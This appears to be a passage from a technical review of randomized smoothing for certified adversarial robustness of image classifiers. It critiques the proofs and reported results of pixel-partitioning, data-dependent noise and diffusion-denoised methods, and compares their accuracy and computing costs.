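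An increase in the average radius can hide a loss on difficult images. With consistency training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, DRS raised the average radius from 0.74 to 0.81, while ordinary accuracy fell from 64.3% to 55.3%. Sun and colleagues explain that this can happen because the radius grows very steeply as the vote share approaches 1. At σ = 1, raising the share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. They also prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an average radius as large as we like, given enough noisy copies. They recommend comparing the best certified accuracy at each radius instead, as in the table of CIFAR-10 results above.

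### The zeros at radius 2.0

In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certifies no images at radius 2.0, while DRS certifies 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on ImageNet with plain training. Ordinary smoothing scores zero because the comparison ran it with noise no higher than σ = 0.5, where 100,000 copies limit the radius to 1.91.

The corresponding limit for DRS is √2 times as large, or about 2.70 at σ = 0.5 and 1.94 at σ = 0.36. DRS with the lower pair of noise levels therefore also certifies nothing at radius 2.0.

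Ordinary smoothing needs more noise to reach this radius, such as the σ = 1.0 that Cohen and colleagues had already used in 2019. Sun and colleagues list results at that noise level for both datasets, which allows a fairer comparison at radius 2.0:

| Dataset and training | Ordinary smoothing, σ = 1.0 | DRS, σ up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 16.6% | 17.4% |
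| ImageNet, plain | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 24.2% | 29.0% |

DRS is still ahead in three of the four rows, but by at most 4.8 points instead of 29. The networks come from different teams, so some of these differences may be due to training.

### Rejoining the halves breaks the proof

The paper's largest gains come from a third set of experiments, in which a diffusion model cleans the noisy images before classification. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 57.8% to 67.9%, but the certified radii behind these figures are too large.

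Xia and colleagues put the two noisy halves back together before denoising because the diffusion model works better on complete images. Every denoised pixel can then depend on noisy pixels from both halves, so a perturbation in one half can influence both votes. The DRS proof assumes that it influences only one.

They justify the step by arguing that a perturbation designed to fool the classifier has a "minor influence" on the denoiser. This is an assumption about the attacker. It may be true of many attacks, but a certificate is supposed to hold without such assumptions. In the description on the project's code page, *DRS*, the developer xiasong0501 promises to upload the whole project before May 2024 and gives no details of this step.

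We can still calculate a valid radius. Each vote now depends on the full noisy image, so the ordinary bound applies to each with the full length of δ. The two guaranteed shares of A are Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_r) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). They add up to more than 1 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r))/2.

This is the DRS radius divided by √2, so the theoretical gain disappears. The two vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius, because if both networks, each including the denoiser, applied the same half-space rule to the full noisy image, a perturbation just longer than this R would change both votes at once.

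Each reported radius in these experiments therefore has to shrink by a factor of √2. An image listed at radius 1.0 has a proven radius of only 0.71. The paper gives accuracies only at certain radii, but certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the neighbouring entries give a range for each corrected figure. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and 0.5:

| Radius | Ordinary smoothing with denoiser | DRS as reported | DRS with the valid radius |
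|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72.1% | 77.5% | 67.9% to 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 67.9% | 56.7% to 67.9% |
| 0.75 | 44.3% | 56.7% | 35.8% to 42.1% |
| 1.0 | 31.8% | 42.1% | 29.8% to 35.8% |
| 1.25 | 24.6% | 35.8% | 21.1% to 29.8% |

At radius 0.75, the reported results put partition-based smoothing 12.4 points ahead of ordinary smoothing, but after correction it is at least 2.2 points behind. At the other radii, the corrected range includes the result for ordinary smoothing, so either method could be ahead.

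On ImageNet, some of the gain at radius 0.5 remains after the correction. The paper reports an increase from 46.2% to 53.4% with the lower pair of noise levels, and the corrected figure lies between 49.0% and 53.4%. But with the halves rejoined, this gain is no longer evidence for smoothing them separately. It could come from combining two networks, or from using σ = 0.36, which may suit this radius better than 0.25 or 0.5. Xia and colleagues did not try σ = 0.36 with ordinary smoothing.

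Denoising each half separately would make the larger DRS radius valid again, but the denoiser would then have to work with half of the pixels, as the classifiers do. The experiments without a denoiser do not have this validity problem, because interpolation enlarges each noisy half using only its own pixels.

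## Can different regions of the input space use different noise levels?

PPRS and DRS divide the pixels of one image. A third approach divides the set of all possible images into regions, each with its own noise level σ. An image far from any decision boundary keeps its label under strong noise and could have a large certified radius, while an image near a boundary is labeled correctly only under weak noise.

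A single σ is a compromise between the two. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) therefore searches for the σ that gives each test image its largest radius. In two of the paper's examples, the best σ was 0.37 instead of the standard 0.5, and 0.42 instead of the standard 0.25. The paper reports that, for networks trained in the ordinary way on noisy images, the search raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet.

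### A certificate for a different classifier

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is certified only for a smoothed classifier with a fixed σ. If σ depends on the image, an attacker who alters the image may also change σ. The altered image then goes to a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate does not cover.

Two neighbouring inputs are enough to show the failure. Suppose an input is a single number, and the base classifier returns "no" between −0.5 and 0.5 and "yes" everywhere else. The program tries σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0 and keeps whichever gives the larger radius:

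| Input | σ | Label | Vote share | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | no | 95% | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1.0 | yes | 62% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | no | 79% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | yes | 63% | 0.34 |

The program labels the input 0 "no" with a radius of 0.42, and the input 0.3 "yes" with a radius of 0.34. Each input lies within the other's certified radius but has a different label, so both certificates are false. If the program used either noise level for all inputs, both inputs would get the same label and the certificates would be valid.

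Alfarra and colleagues state that their goal is to find the best σ that keeps the label an image gets at a standard noise level. This condition does not prevent false certificates. If the standard level is σ = 0.25, the input 0.8 gets the label "yes" at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, and has a larger radius, 0.57, at σ = 1.0. But the input 0.3 lies inside that radius and has the label "no" at the standard level.

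### Storing earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repair it with a memory. The program stores every input it has labelled, together with its label and certified ball, and checks each new input against the list:

1. If the new input lies inside a stored ball with a different label, it takes the stored label, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
2. If it lies outside but its ball overlaps a stored ball with a different label, its ball shrinks until the two no longer overlap.

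In the example, if the input 0 arrives first, the input 0.3 gets the label "no" with a radius of 0.12. If 0.3 arrives first, 0 gets the label "yes" with a radius of 0.04. Every certificate now holds, but the labels depend on the order of arrival.

An attacker can exploit this by submitting the altered image before the original. The program then stores the altered image's label and later gives the original the same label. The certificate holds only because the program has changed its answer for the original.

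Súkeník and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the list keeps growing, that a restart erases the guarantees, and that two phones with the same classifier but separate memories can give neighbouring images different labels. They find the same dependence on order in a 2021 method by Lei Wang and others, which also stores regions of the input space, each with its own σ.

The most serious objection from Súkeník and colleagues is that the radius formula becomes unnecessary. Once the memory enforces the guarantee, any radius is acceptable as long as balls with different labels do not overlap. Because test images are far apart, Súkeník and colleagues estimate that a program could give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without such an overlap. Alfarra and colleagues never found an overlap in their experiments, so the memory never changed a result, and their reported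 gains come entirely from the formula that is invalid without the memory.

### How fast can σ change?

A program without a memory could let σ vary gently from one image to the next. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how gently. Let σ₀ be the noise level at an image x₀ and σ₁ the level at a neighbour x₁. When the two differ, the worst-case region in the proof is no longer a half-space but a ball or everything outside a ball. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, no certificate based on the vote share at x₀ can cover x₁ when

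σ₁/σ₀ < √( 1 − 2√( ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d ) ),

where d is again the number of pixel values. A slightly sharper version gives these minimum ratios, with ImageNet images at 256×256 pixels:

| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.999, the certificate cannot cover any neighbour with σ below about 0.477, even one almost identical to the image. Covering neighbours at a useful distance requires their σ to be even closer to 0.5.

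The length of the noise vector limits how much the noise levels can differ. On CIFAR-10 this length typically varies by only 1.3% around σ√d, so the lengths at σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.47 rarely overlap. A worst-case base classifier can tell the two noise levels apart by length alone and give them different labels. As d grows, the length varies less in relative terms, and the permitted difference between noise levels shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

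Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid method within this limit. In it, σ can change by at most a factor of e^(rD) between images a distance D apart. They mostly set r to 0.01, which allows a change of about 1% over a distance of 1. Their rule adds more noise to images that are far from their 20 nearest training images. If two images differ by 5 in their average distance to these neighbours, their noise levels differ by only 5%.

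The gains were small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method did better than a constant σ at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because some images could exceed the usual ceiling on the radius, but it generally did worse at 0.5. For a given σ₀ and vote share, its radius can never exceed the ordinary one, because the proof must also account for neighbours with other noise levels. Numerical problems kept the team from computing radii for ImageNet.

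Using the same mixture of noise levels for every image would avoid having to choose a level for each one. Rostermundt and Anderson's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing* reports higher certified accuracy with such a mixture, but its proof and experiments do not seem to match. The proof adds independent Gaussian draws together, which produces a single, wider Gaussian. With 100 levels between 0.25 and 0.5, its σ would be about 3.8, far too much noise for the reported accuracies. The experiments more likely picked one level at random for each noisy copy of an image, and the radius formula, which uses the largest σ, is wrong for that procedure. For example, if each copy gets σ = 0.25 or 0.5 with equal probability and a flat decision boundary lies 0.5 away, the predicted class gets 91% of the votes and the formula gives a radius of 0.67, which extends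 past the boundary.

### Certifying the choice of σ

*Dual Randomized Smoothing: Beyond Global Noise Variance* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives a way to use very different noise levels without a memory. Despite the similar name, the method is unrelated to the DRS of Xia and colleagues and does not split images.

It requires σ to be constant near each image, although σ may jump elsewhere. Suppose every image within a distance R_σ of x gets the same noise level as x, and the ordinary formula at that level gives a radius R_c. Within the smaller of the two distances, an attacker always faces the same smoothed classifier, and that classifier's certificate holds. The certified radius is therefore

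R = min(R_σ, R_c).

The dimension limit does not apply, because all images inside the certified ball have the same noise level. Sun, Mao and Vechev attribute this freedom from the limit to a different proof technique, but the argument also works with the original theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

To find R_σ, they treat the choice of noise level as a classification problem and smooth it as well. On CIFAR-10 the candidates are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the program takes four steps:

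1. Add noise at σ = 1.0 to many copies of the image and let a selector network assign each copy one of the three candidates.
2. Take the most common candidate as σ for this image, and compute R_σ from its vote share with the ordinary formula.
3. Add noise at the chosen σ to new copies of the image, classify them and compute R_c.
4. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

The selector always uses the same noise level, so its own certificate is valid. Suppose it picks σ = 0.5 for an image, and the classifier then gives the winning label 99% of the vote, for an R_c of 1.16. If σ = 0.5 won 90% of the selector's vote, R_σ is 1.28, which exceeds 1.16, so the image keeps its full radius. If it won only 70%, R_σ is 0.52, which reduces the final radius to 0.52.

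Splitting the usual failure probability of 0.1% between the two certificates barely reduces the certified radius. With σ = 1.0, 100,000 copies and an observed vote share of 80%, the radius falls from 0.828 to 0.827.

The selector learns from training images labelled with the candidate that gave the largest radius. Training penalises a poor choice less if it gives a radius close to the largest, and also rewards consistent answers under noise, which raises R_σ.

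#### Small and large radii

Sun, Mao and Vechev tested the method with a diffusion model that cleans each noisy copy before classification. They used 10,000 copies per vote, which limits the radius to 1.60 at σ = 0.5. The table compares fixed noise levels with the selector, first with the same classifier and then with a classifier trained further on the selected noise levels. Multiscale, an earlier method, always uses the highest noise level at which it can certify the image.

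| Dataset, radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Selector, same classifier | Selector, further training | Multiscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 41.3% | 45.3% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 29.0% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
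| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, 0 | not tested | 74.4% | 56.0% | 67.8% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | not tested | 64.4% | 47.8% | 54.6% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | not tested | 52.4% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | not tested | 34.8% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 33.6% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | not tested | 0% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 17.0% | 25.2% |

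The selector works at both small and large radii, which no fixed noise level does. With further training on CIFAR-10, it is far more accurate at small radii than a fixed level of σ = 1.0, and it still certifies some images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. It also beats Multiscale at most radii.

But someone who knows in advance which radius matters would do better with a fixed σ in nearly every row of the table. With the same classifier, at least one fixed level beats the selector at every radius. With further training, the selector beats every fixed level only at radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10, and that comparison gives the selector an advantage because the fixed levels got no further training.

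A selector would match or beat every fixed noise level if it always chose the best σ and its own certified radius never limited the final one. The shortfall therefore comes from choosing wrongly and from having to certify the choice. A final radius of 1.0 requires the chosen level to win 84% of the selector's vote at σ = 1.0, and a radius of 2.0 requires 97.7%. Adding a fourth candidate level, 0.75, made selection harder and lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%.

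Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 for Multiscale. The selector's vote accounts for the 60% increase over ordinary smoothing. Preparing the selector's training labels took six hours on one card for CIFAR-10, but about 5,400 card-hours for ImageNet.

The condition also allows each region to have its own base classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev combined separate networks for weak and strong noise in this way. By the same argument, a certified selector could choose between a fine and a coarse pixel grid for PPRS, since the grid would stay the same throughout the certified ball.

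### A fast search that skips this check

Kung and Chen (2023), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, also look for the best σ for each image. They observed that the certified radius is usually quasiconcave in σ, meaning that it rises to a single peak and then falls as σ increases. This held for up to 98% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% to 93% of ImageNet images in their tests.

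The search is fast because the radius has a single peak across the range of noise levels. The program starts in the middle of the range and estimates the radius slightly above and slightly below that point, using 500 noisy copies for each estimate. It keeps the half of the range on the side with the larger estimate, and repeats. About six rounds are enough, which adds only 7% to the running time. The program then compares the noise level it found with the standard σ and uses whichever gives the larger radius. Kung and Chen report that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 rose from 41% to 54%.

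The search does not meet the soundness condition because it does not ensure that an altered image would get the same σ. The estimates are random, so even two runs on the same image can end at different values. The single peak only helps the program find the best σ for the image it has received.

Kung and Chen concede that a deployed system may need a consistent σ, and they suggest two ways to provide one. The first is the memory of Alfarra and colleagues, which has problems. The second is to choose one σ in advance for a two-way task, such as "cat" or "not cat", and use it for every image. This is sound because σ no longer depends on the input, and it raised the average radius for cats from 0.25 to 0.34. But it amounts to ordinary smoothing with a better-tuned noise level.

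The 54% is roughly an estimate of what a perfect selector could reach if the selector itself did not need a certificate. It is not a valid certified accuracy for a deployed classifier, because it comes from the search on individual images.

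## Do learned denoisers do the same job better?

Choosing σ well for each image does not remove noise from the copies that the classifier must label. PPRS removes some by averaging the pixels within groups called super-pixels, but a network can also learn to remove noise or to classify images in spite of it. Such networks probably do better on photographs, although nobody seems to have tested them against super-pixels under equal conditions.

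### Classifiers trained on noise

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with noise augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image every time it is used. The network learns to return the label of the clean image.

Salman and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. It certified 7% of test images at radius 0.25 after training on clean images, compared with 59% after training on noisy ones. Even with no radius requirement, the network trained on clean images labelled only 10% correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. Lin and colleagues also found sharp drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without noise training.

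The 7% makes it harder to explain one of the PPRS figures, the 35.1% of CIFAR-10 images that Goli and Farnia certified without super-pixels. If their ResNet-18 was trained only on clean images and behaved like this network, it could hardly have reached 35.1% at radius 0.25. Either the figure is for a smaller radius and weak noise, or the network was trained with some noise.

Better forms of noise training have raised certified accuracy without a denoiser. SmoothAdv trains the network on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and MACER trains it to enlarge the certified radius directly. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier papers' results at the best of three noise levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 43% with plain noise training, 57.6% with SmoothAdv and 59.0% with MACER.

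### Denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two training goals. The first is to minimize the average squared difference between the pixel values of the cleaned copy and the original image. This requires only unlabelled images. The second, which they call stability, is to make the classifier give the cleaned copy the same label as the original. If the classifier's internal workings are hidden, the denoiser can learn from other networks instead.

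The table shows certified accuracy with the best denoiser trained on the classifier itself. Each value uses 10,000 noisy copies and the best noise level for that radius. The available levels were 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, plus 0.12 on CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Radius | Clean training, no denoiser | Clean training, denoiser | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.25 | 18% | 42% | 47% |
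| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1% | 29% | 36% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0% | 10% | 26% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 7% | 56% | 59% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 3% | 41% | 45% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 0% | 13% | 13% |

On CIFAR-10 the denoiser works almost as well as noise training. On ImageNet it closes about four fifths of the gap to noise training at radius 0.5, but only about a fifth at 1.5. Training the ImageNet denoisers for stability from the start took too much compute, so Salman and colleagues first trained them to match the original images and then adjusted them for stability.

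The ResNet-18 rows are the closest published counterpart to the PPRS experiments on ImageNet, but the two can't be compared directly because the PPRS experiments use a ten-label test and an unstated radius.

Denoisers trained for stability left strange artefacts in the cleaned images, but more images could be certified with them than with denoisers whose output looked better. How clear an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to its certified radius. This matters for PPRS because Goli and Farnia's argument relies partly on example images in which averaging makes the noisy objects easier to see.

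Salman and colleagues also ran noisy images through their denoisers before sending them to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks they could not inspect or retrain. In a test with 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each, the denoisers raised certified accuracy on all four.

### One step of a diffusion model

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model that already existed. Such a model learns from images at many noise levels, numbered by a timestep t. At timestep t the training image is

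√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where x is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the program has to convert between the two:

1. Add Gaussian noise with level σ to the image.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
3. Multiply the noisy copy by √α_t. The image and the noise then have the same strengths as in training at that timestep.
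4. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and classify the estimate.

These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which is twice the usual range. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale therefore becomes 1.0. The matching α_t is 0.5, and the program multiplies the noisy copy by 0.71. A radius calculated on the wider scale must be halved to convert it to the usual one. The timestep depends only on σ, so the standard certificate holds.

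Carlini and colleagues found that denoising a copy of an image over many steps, with fresh noise added at each, produces a sharper picture but less accurate classification, because some of the new detail belongs to a different object. Denoising in a single step produces a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original.

More steps can help if they add no noise. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, such a sampler ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy. At σ = 1.0, it raised a standard network's accuracy on cleaned copies from 35.8% to 53.8%. With a stronger classifier, the gain was only 3.2 points. These figures measure accuracy on individual copies, not certified accuracy.

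#### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. They certified 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each and obtained these accuracies:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
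| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier method in their comparison reached 57% at radius 0.5. At radius 3.0, however, the best noise-trained system reached 23.4%, well above their 13.1%. They suspect that under very strong noise the diffusion model fills in features of the wrong class.

The number of copies probably contributes too. At σ = 1.0, a radius of 3.0 can be certified from 10,000 copies only if at most three of them get a different label. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 can get a different label, a proportion more than three times as large.

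Much of the improvement at small radii may come from the classifier, which was trained on extra data and labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how much the denoiser itself contributes.

#### CIFAR-10 without extra data

In a test on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues avoided the extra data by using a diffusion model and a Wide-ResNet classifier that were both trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The classifier was trained only on clean images. The table below compares its certified accuracies with those of the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues. Both teams used 100,000 copies, but the architectures differ.

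| σ | Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise training | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.25 | Diffusion step | 84% | 71% | 56% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Noise training | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| 0.5 | Diffusion step | 66% | 55% | 44% | 34% | 26% |
| 1.0 | Noise training | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% |
| 1.0 | Diffusion step | 33% | 28% | 23% | 18% | 14% |

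The diffusion step is clearly ahead at σ = 0.25, about level at 0.5 and clearly behind at 1.0. Goli and Farnia report that super-pixels help more as the noise increases, up to a point. A learned denoiser with an unmodified classifier therefore looks weakest under strong noise, though the table doesn't show that super-pixels would do better there.

Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on cleaned copies raised its certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. A larger classifier trained on extra data reached 63.0% without this fine-tuning and 65.5% with it. A classifier placed after a super-pixel step would probably benefit from similar training on averaged copies.

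Carlini and colleagues also tested whether the denoiser's training matters, keeping the classifier fixed. At σ = 0.5, the classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of cleaned copies with a denoiser trained only on noise of that strength, 68.1% with one trained on three noise levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Changing only the denoiser therefore raised accuracy by about 12 points.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

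Later methods mostly adapt the classifier to the cleaned images or merge it with the denoiser. *DiffSmooth* (2023) combined diffusion models with noise-trained classifiers by smoothing the classifier's predictions locally around each cleaned image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) treats the noisy versions of an image as points on one path from the clean image to pure noise. It trains a network to represent them all consistently, so a single pass through it can replace the separate denoiser and classifier.

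*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. If ε is the noise in a copy and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, both scaled to standard deviation 1, the cleaned image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The error in the estimate is multiplied by σ, so under strong noise the classifier receives images unlike those it learned from. Training starts from a random noise vector and adjusts it in several steps to make the classifier's error on the cleaned image as large as possible, and the classifier then learns to label that image correctly. The denoiser stays fixed, and each noisy copy still needs only one denoising step and one classification.

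The paper describes its results as a new state of the art. It reports certified accuracy of 74%, 64% and 56% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, about 3, 10 and 18 points higher than Carlini and colleagues. At the usual noise levels, the figures for 1.0 and 1.5 require σ of at least 0.5. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues ran a classifier at a fixed σ = 0.5, also with one diffusion step, and its results were about 10, 12 and 21 points lower than the paper's.

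In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without noise training or a denoiser, but the two sets of results are not comparable. Their method runs the network once, approximates its response to noise as linear, and uses that approximation to derive a distribution over label probabilities, from which it samples. The confidence bound accounts for the randomness of those samples but not for the error in the linear approximation, so it does not bound the share of real noisy copies that get the label.

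### What a denoiser can learn that a pixel mean cannot

Goli and Farnia argue that super-pixel algorithms can avoid overfitting because they use no information from other images. Learned denoisers depend heavily on their training. When Carlini and colleagues trained one only on noise of σ = 0.25 and used it at 0.5, the classifier's accuracy fell to 16.2%. A super-pixel algorithm avoids this mismatch because it isn't trained on noise, although the number of groups still needs tuning for each dataset. But a diffusion model trained on the full range of noise levels largely avoids the mismatch too.

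A small example shows the advantage of learning. Suppose the only possible images are v and −v, each with 16 pixels measured as differences from mid-grey. In v, ten pixels are +0.25 and six are −0.25. The base classifier uses only the sign of the first pixel, which is +0.25 in v, and σ is 0.5.

For a noisy copy z, the denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns the average of the two images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced z. This works out as

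v · tanh(v·z/σ²),

where tanh is a function that runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its input. The first pixel therefore gets the right sign whenever v·z does. Different cleaning steps give these radii for the image v:

| Cleaning step | p_A | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Mean of all 16 pixels | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the ten equal pixels | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Learned denoiser | 0.98 | 1.00 |

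The third row shows what perfect super-pixels would achieve. The learned denoiser does better because it also uses the six dark pixels, whose positions are evidence about the first pixel. A super-pixel mean uses only the pixels in its own group. No cleaning step can add information to the noisy copy, but a learned one can use more of that information to estimate the pixel that the classifier uses.

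The same knowledge reduces the radius when the image is unfamiliar. If all 16 pixels are +0.25, the learned denoiser still returns a multiple of v, in which six pixels have the wrong sign. Its radius falls to 0.25, while the mean of all 16 pixels now gives 1.00. Goli and Farnia's argument is therefore somewhat persuasive for images unlike any in the denoiser's training set, but much less so for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where training images are plentiful and closely resemble the test images.

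### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare super-pixels with a learned denoiser using the same classifier, σ and radius. Goli and Farnia do not cite denoised smoothing, and the DRS experiments with a diffusion model do not average pixels.

The experiment would not be difficult. It needs one classifier with fixed weights, such as a Wide-ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and one set of test images. Every method would receive the same 100,000 noisy copies of each image, at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and only the cleaning step would change:

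- no cleaning
- the mean of each 2×2 square
- SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb super-pixels
- a denoiser trained at the chosen σ
- one step of a diffusion model.

The number of super-pixels should be chosen using a separate set of images. Certified accuracy at each radius would then show how much each cleaning step contributes, and the difference in accuracy between the super-pixels and the denoisers would show how much learning helps.

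Using the same test images throughout also makes small differences easier to detect. With 1,000 images, if the results of two methods differ on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points. With separate sets of images and accuracies near 50%, it would be about 2.2 points.

A second round should give each cleaning step its own copy of the classifier, trained further for the same amount of time on images cleaned by that step. It should also include a classifier trained on noisy images and used without cleaning. Otherwise, the result might only show which step produces images that an unmodified network processes most like clean photographs. To test the overfitting argument, both rounds would also need types of images the denoisers had never seen, such as X-rays or satellite photographs, and a classifier trained to label them.

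## What do these methods cost in computing time?

Computing a certified radius takes far more computing time than getting a label from an ordinary classifier, because the program runs the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the image instead of on one image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. They base this on the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported for a single graphics card, or about 1.1 milliseconds per noisy copy. Lin and colleagues used a newer card and a different network, and measured 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet image and 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

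Prediction is much faster without a radius. At 1.1 milliseconds per copy, a vote among 100 copies takes about a tenth of a second, and one among 10,000 takes 11 seconds. A researcher who only wants to know how robust a classifier is can certify a sample of test images once and then predict without radii. But an operator who wants to accept an image only if no attacker within some limit could have changed its predicted label has to certify every image that arrives.

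### What partitioning adds

A fixed grid of squares adds almost no computing time, since averaging takes about one addition per pixel value. It could even save time, because squares of 7×7 pixels turn a 224×224 image into a 32×32 grid of means, and a convolutional network that took this grid as input would do about 1/49 of the work per copy. Pfrommer and colleagues mention an earlier method that smooths in a lower-dimensional space mainly for speed. The same certificate would apply as for any other base classifier, although a network given only 32×32 means may be less accurate.

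Super-pixels take more computing time because the program has to find new groups of pixels in every noisy copy. Goli and Farnia report no running times, so the total depends on how long one segmentation takes. Each millisecond of segmentation per copy adds 100 seconds per certified image. A 1-millisecond segmentation would roughly double the computing time on ImageNet, and a 100-millisecond segmentation would add almost three hours per image. On CIFAR-10, where the network needs about 0.1 milliseconds per copy, a 1-millisecond segmentation would make certification take about eleven times as long.

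SLIC compares each pixel with about four nearby group centres, so ten rounds on a 224×224 image take about 2 million distance calculations, far less work than a pass through a ResNet. Segmentation might add little computing time if it runs on a graphics card. If it runs on the computer's main processor, the network may be idle most of the time while it waits for segmentation to finish.

DRS needs two votes of 100,000 noisy copies each. Xia and colleagues enlarge each half of the image to full size before classifying it, so each of the 200,000 passes takes as long as an ordinary one. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, an ImageNet image would take about 220 seconds, and the 500 test images about 31 GPU-hours per noise level. Training also takes twice as much computation, because each half has its own network. If the networks took the halves at their original size, the two together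 would need only about as much computation as one network on the full image.

Using a diffusion model means running a large network on every noisy copy. The one that Xia and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 50 million parameters, and the one for ImageNet is 11 times as large. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing with a diffusion step on CIFAR-10, or about 1.4 milliseconds per copy. That is about 14 times as long as Lin and colleagues measured per copy without a denoiser, though the hardware may differ. By these figures, a super-pixel step would be faster than a diffusion step on CIFAR-10 if one segmentation took less than about 1.3 milliseconds.

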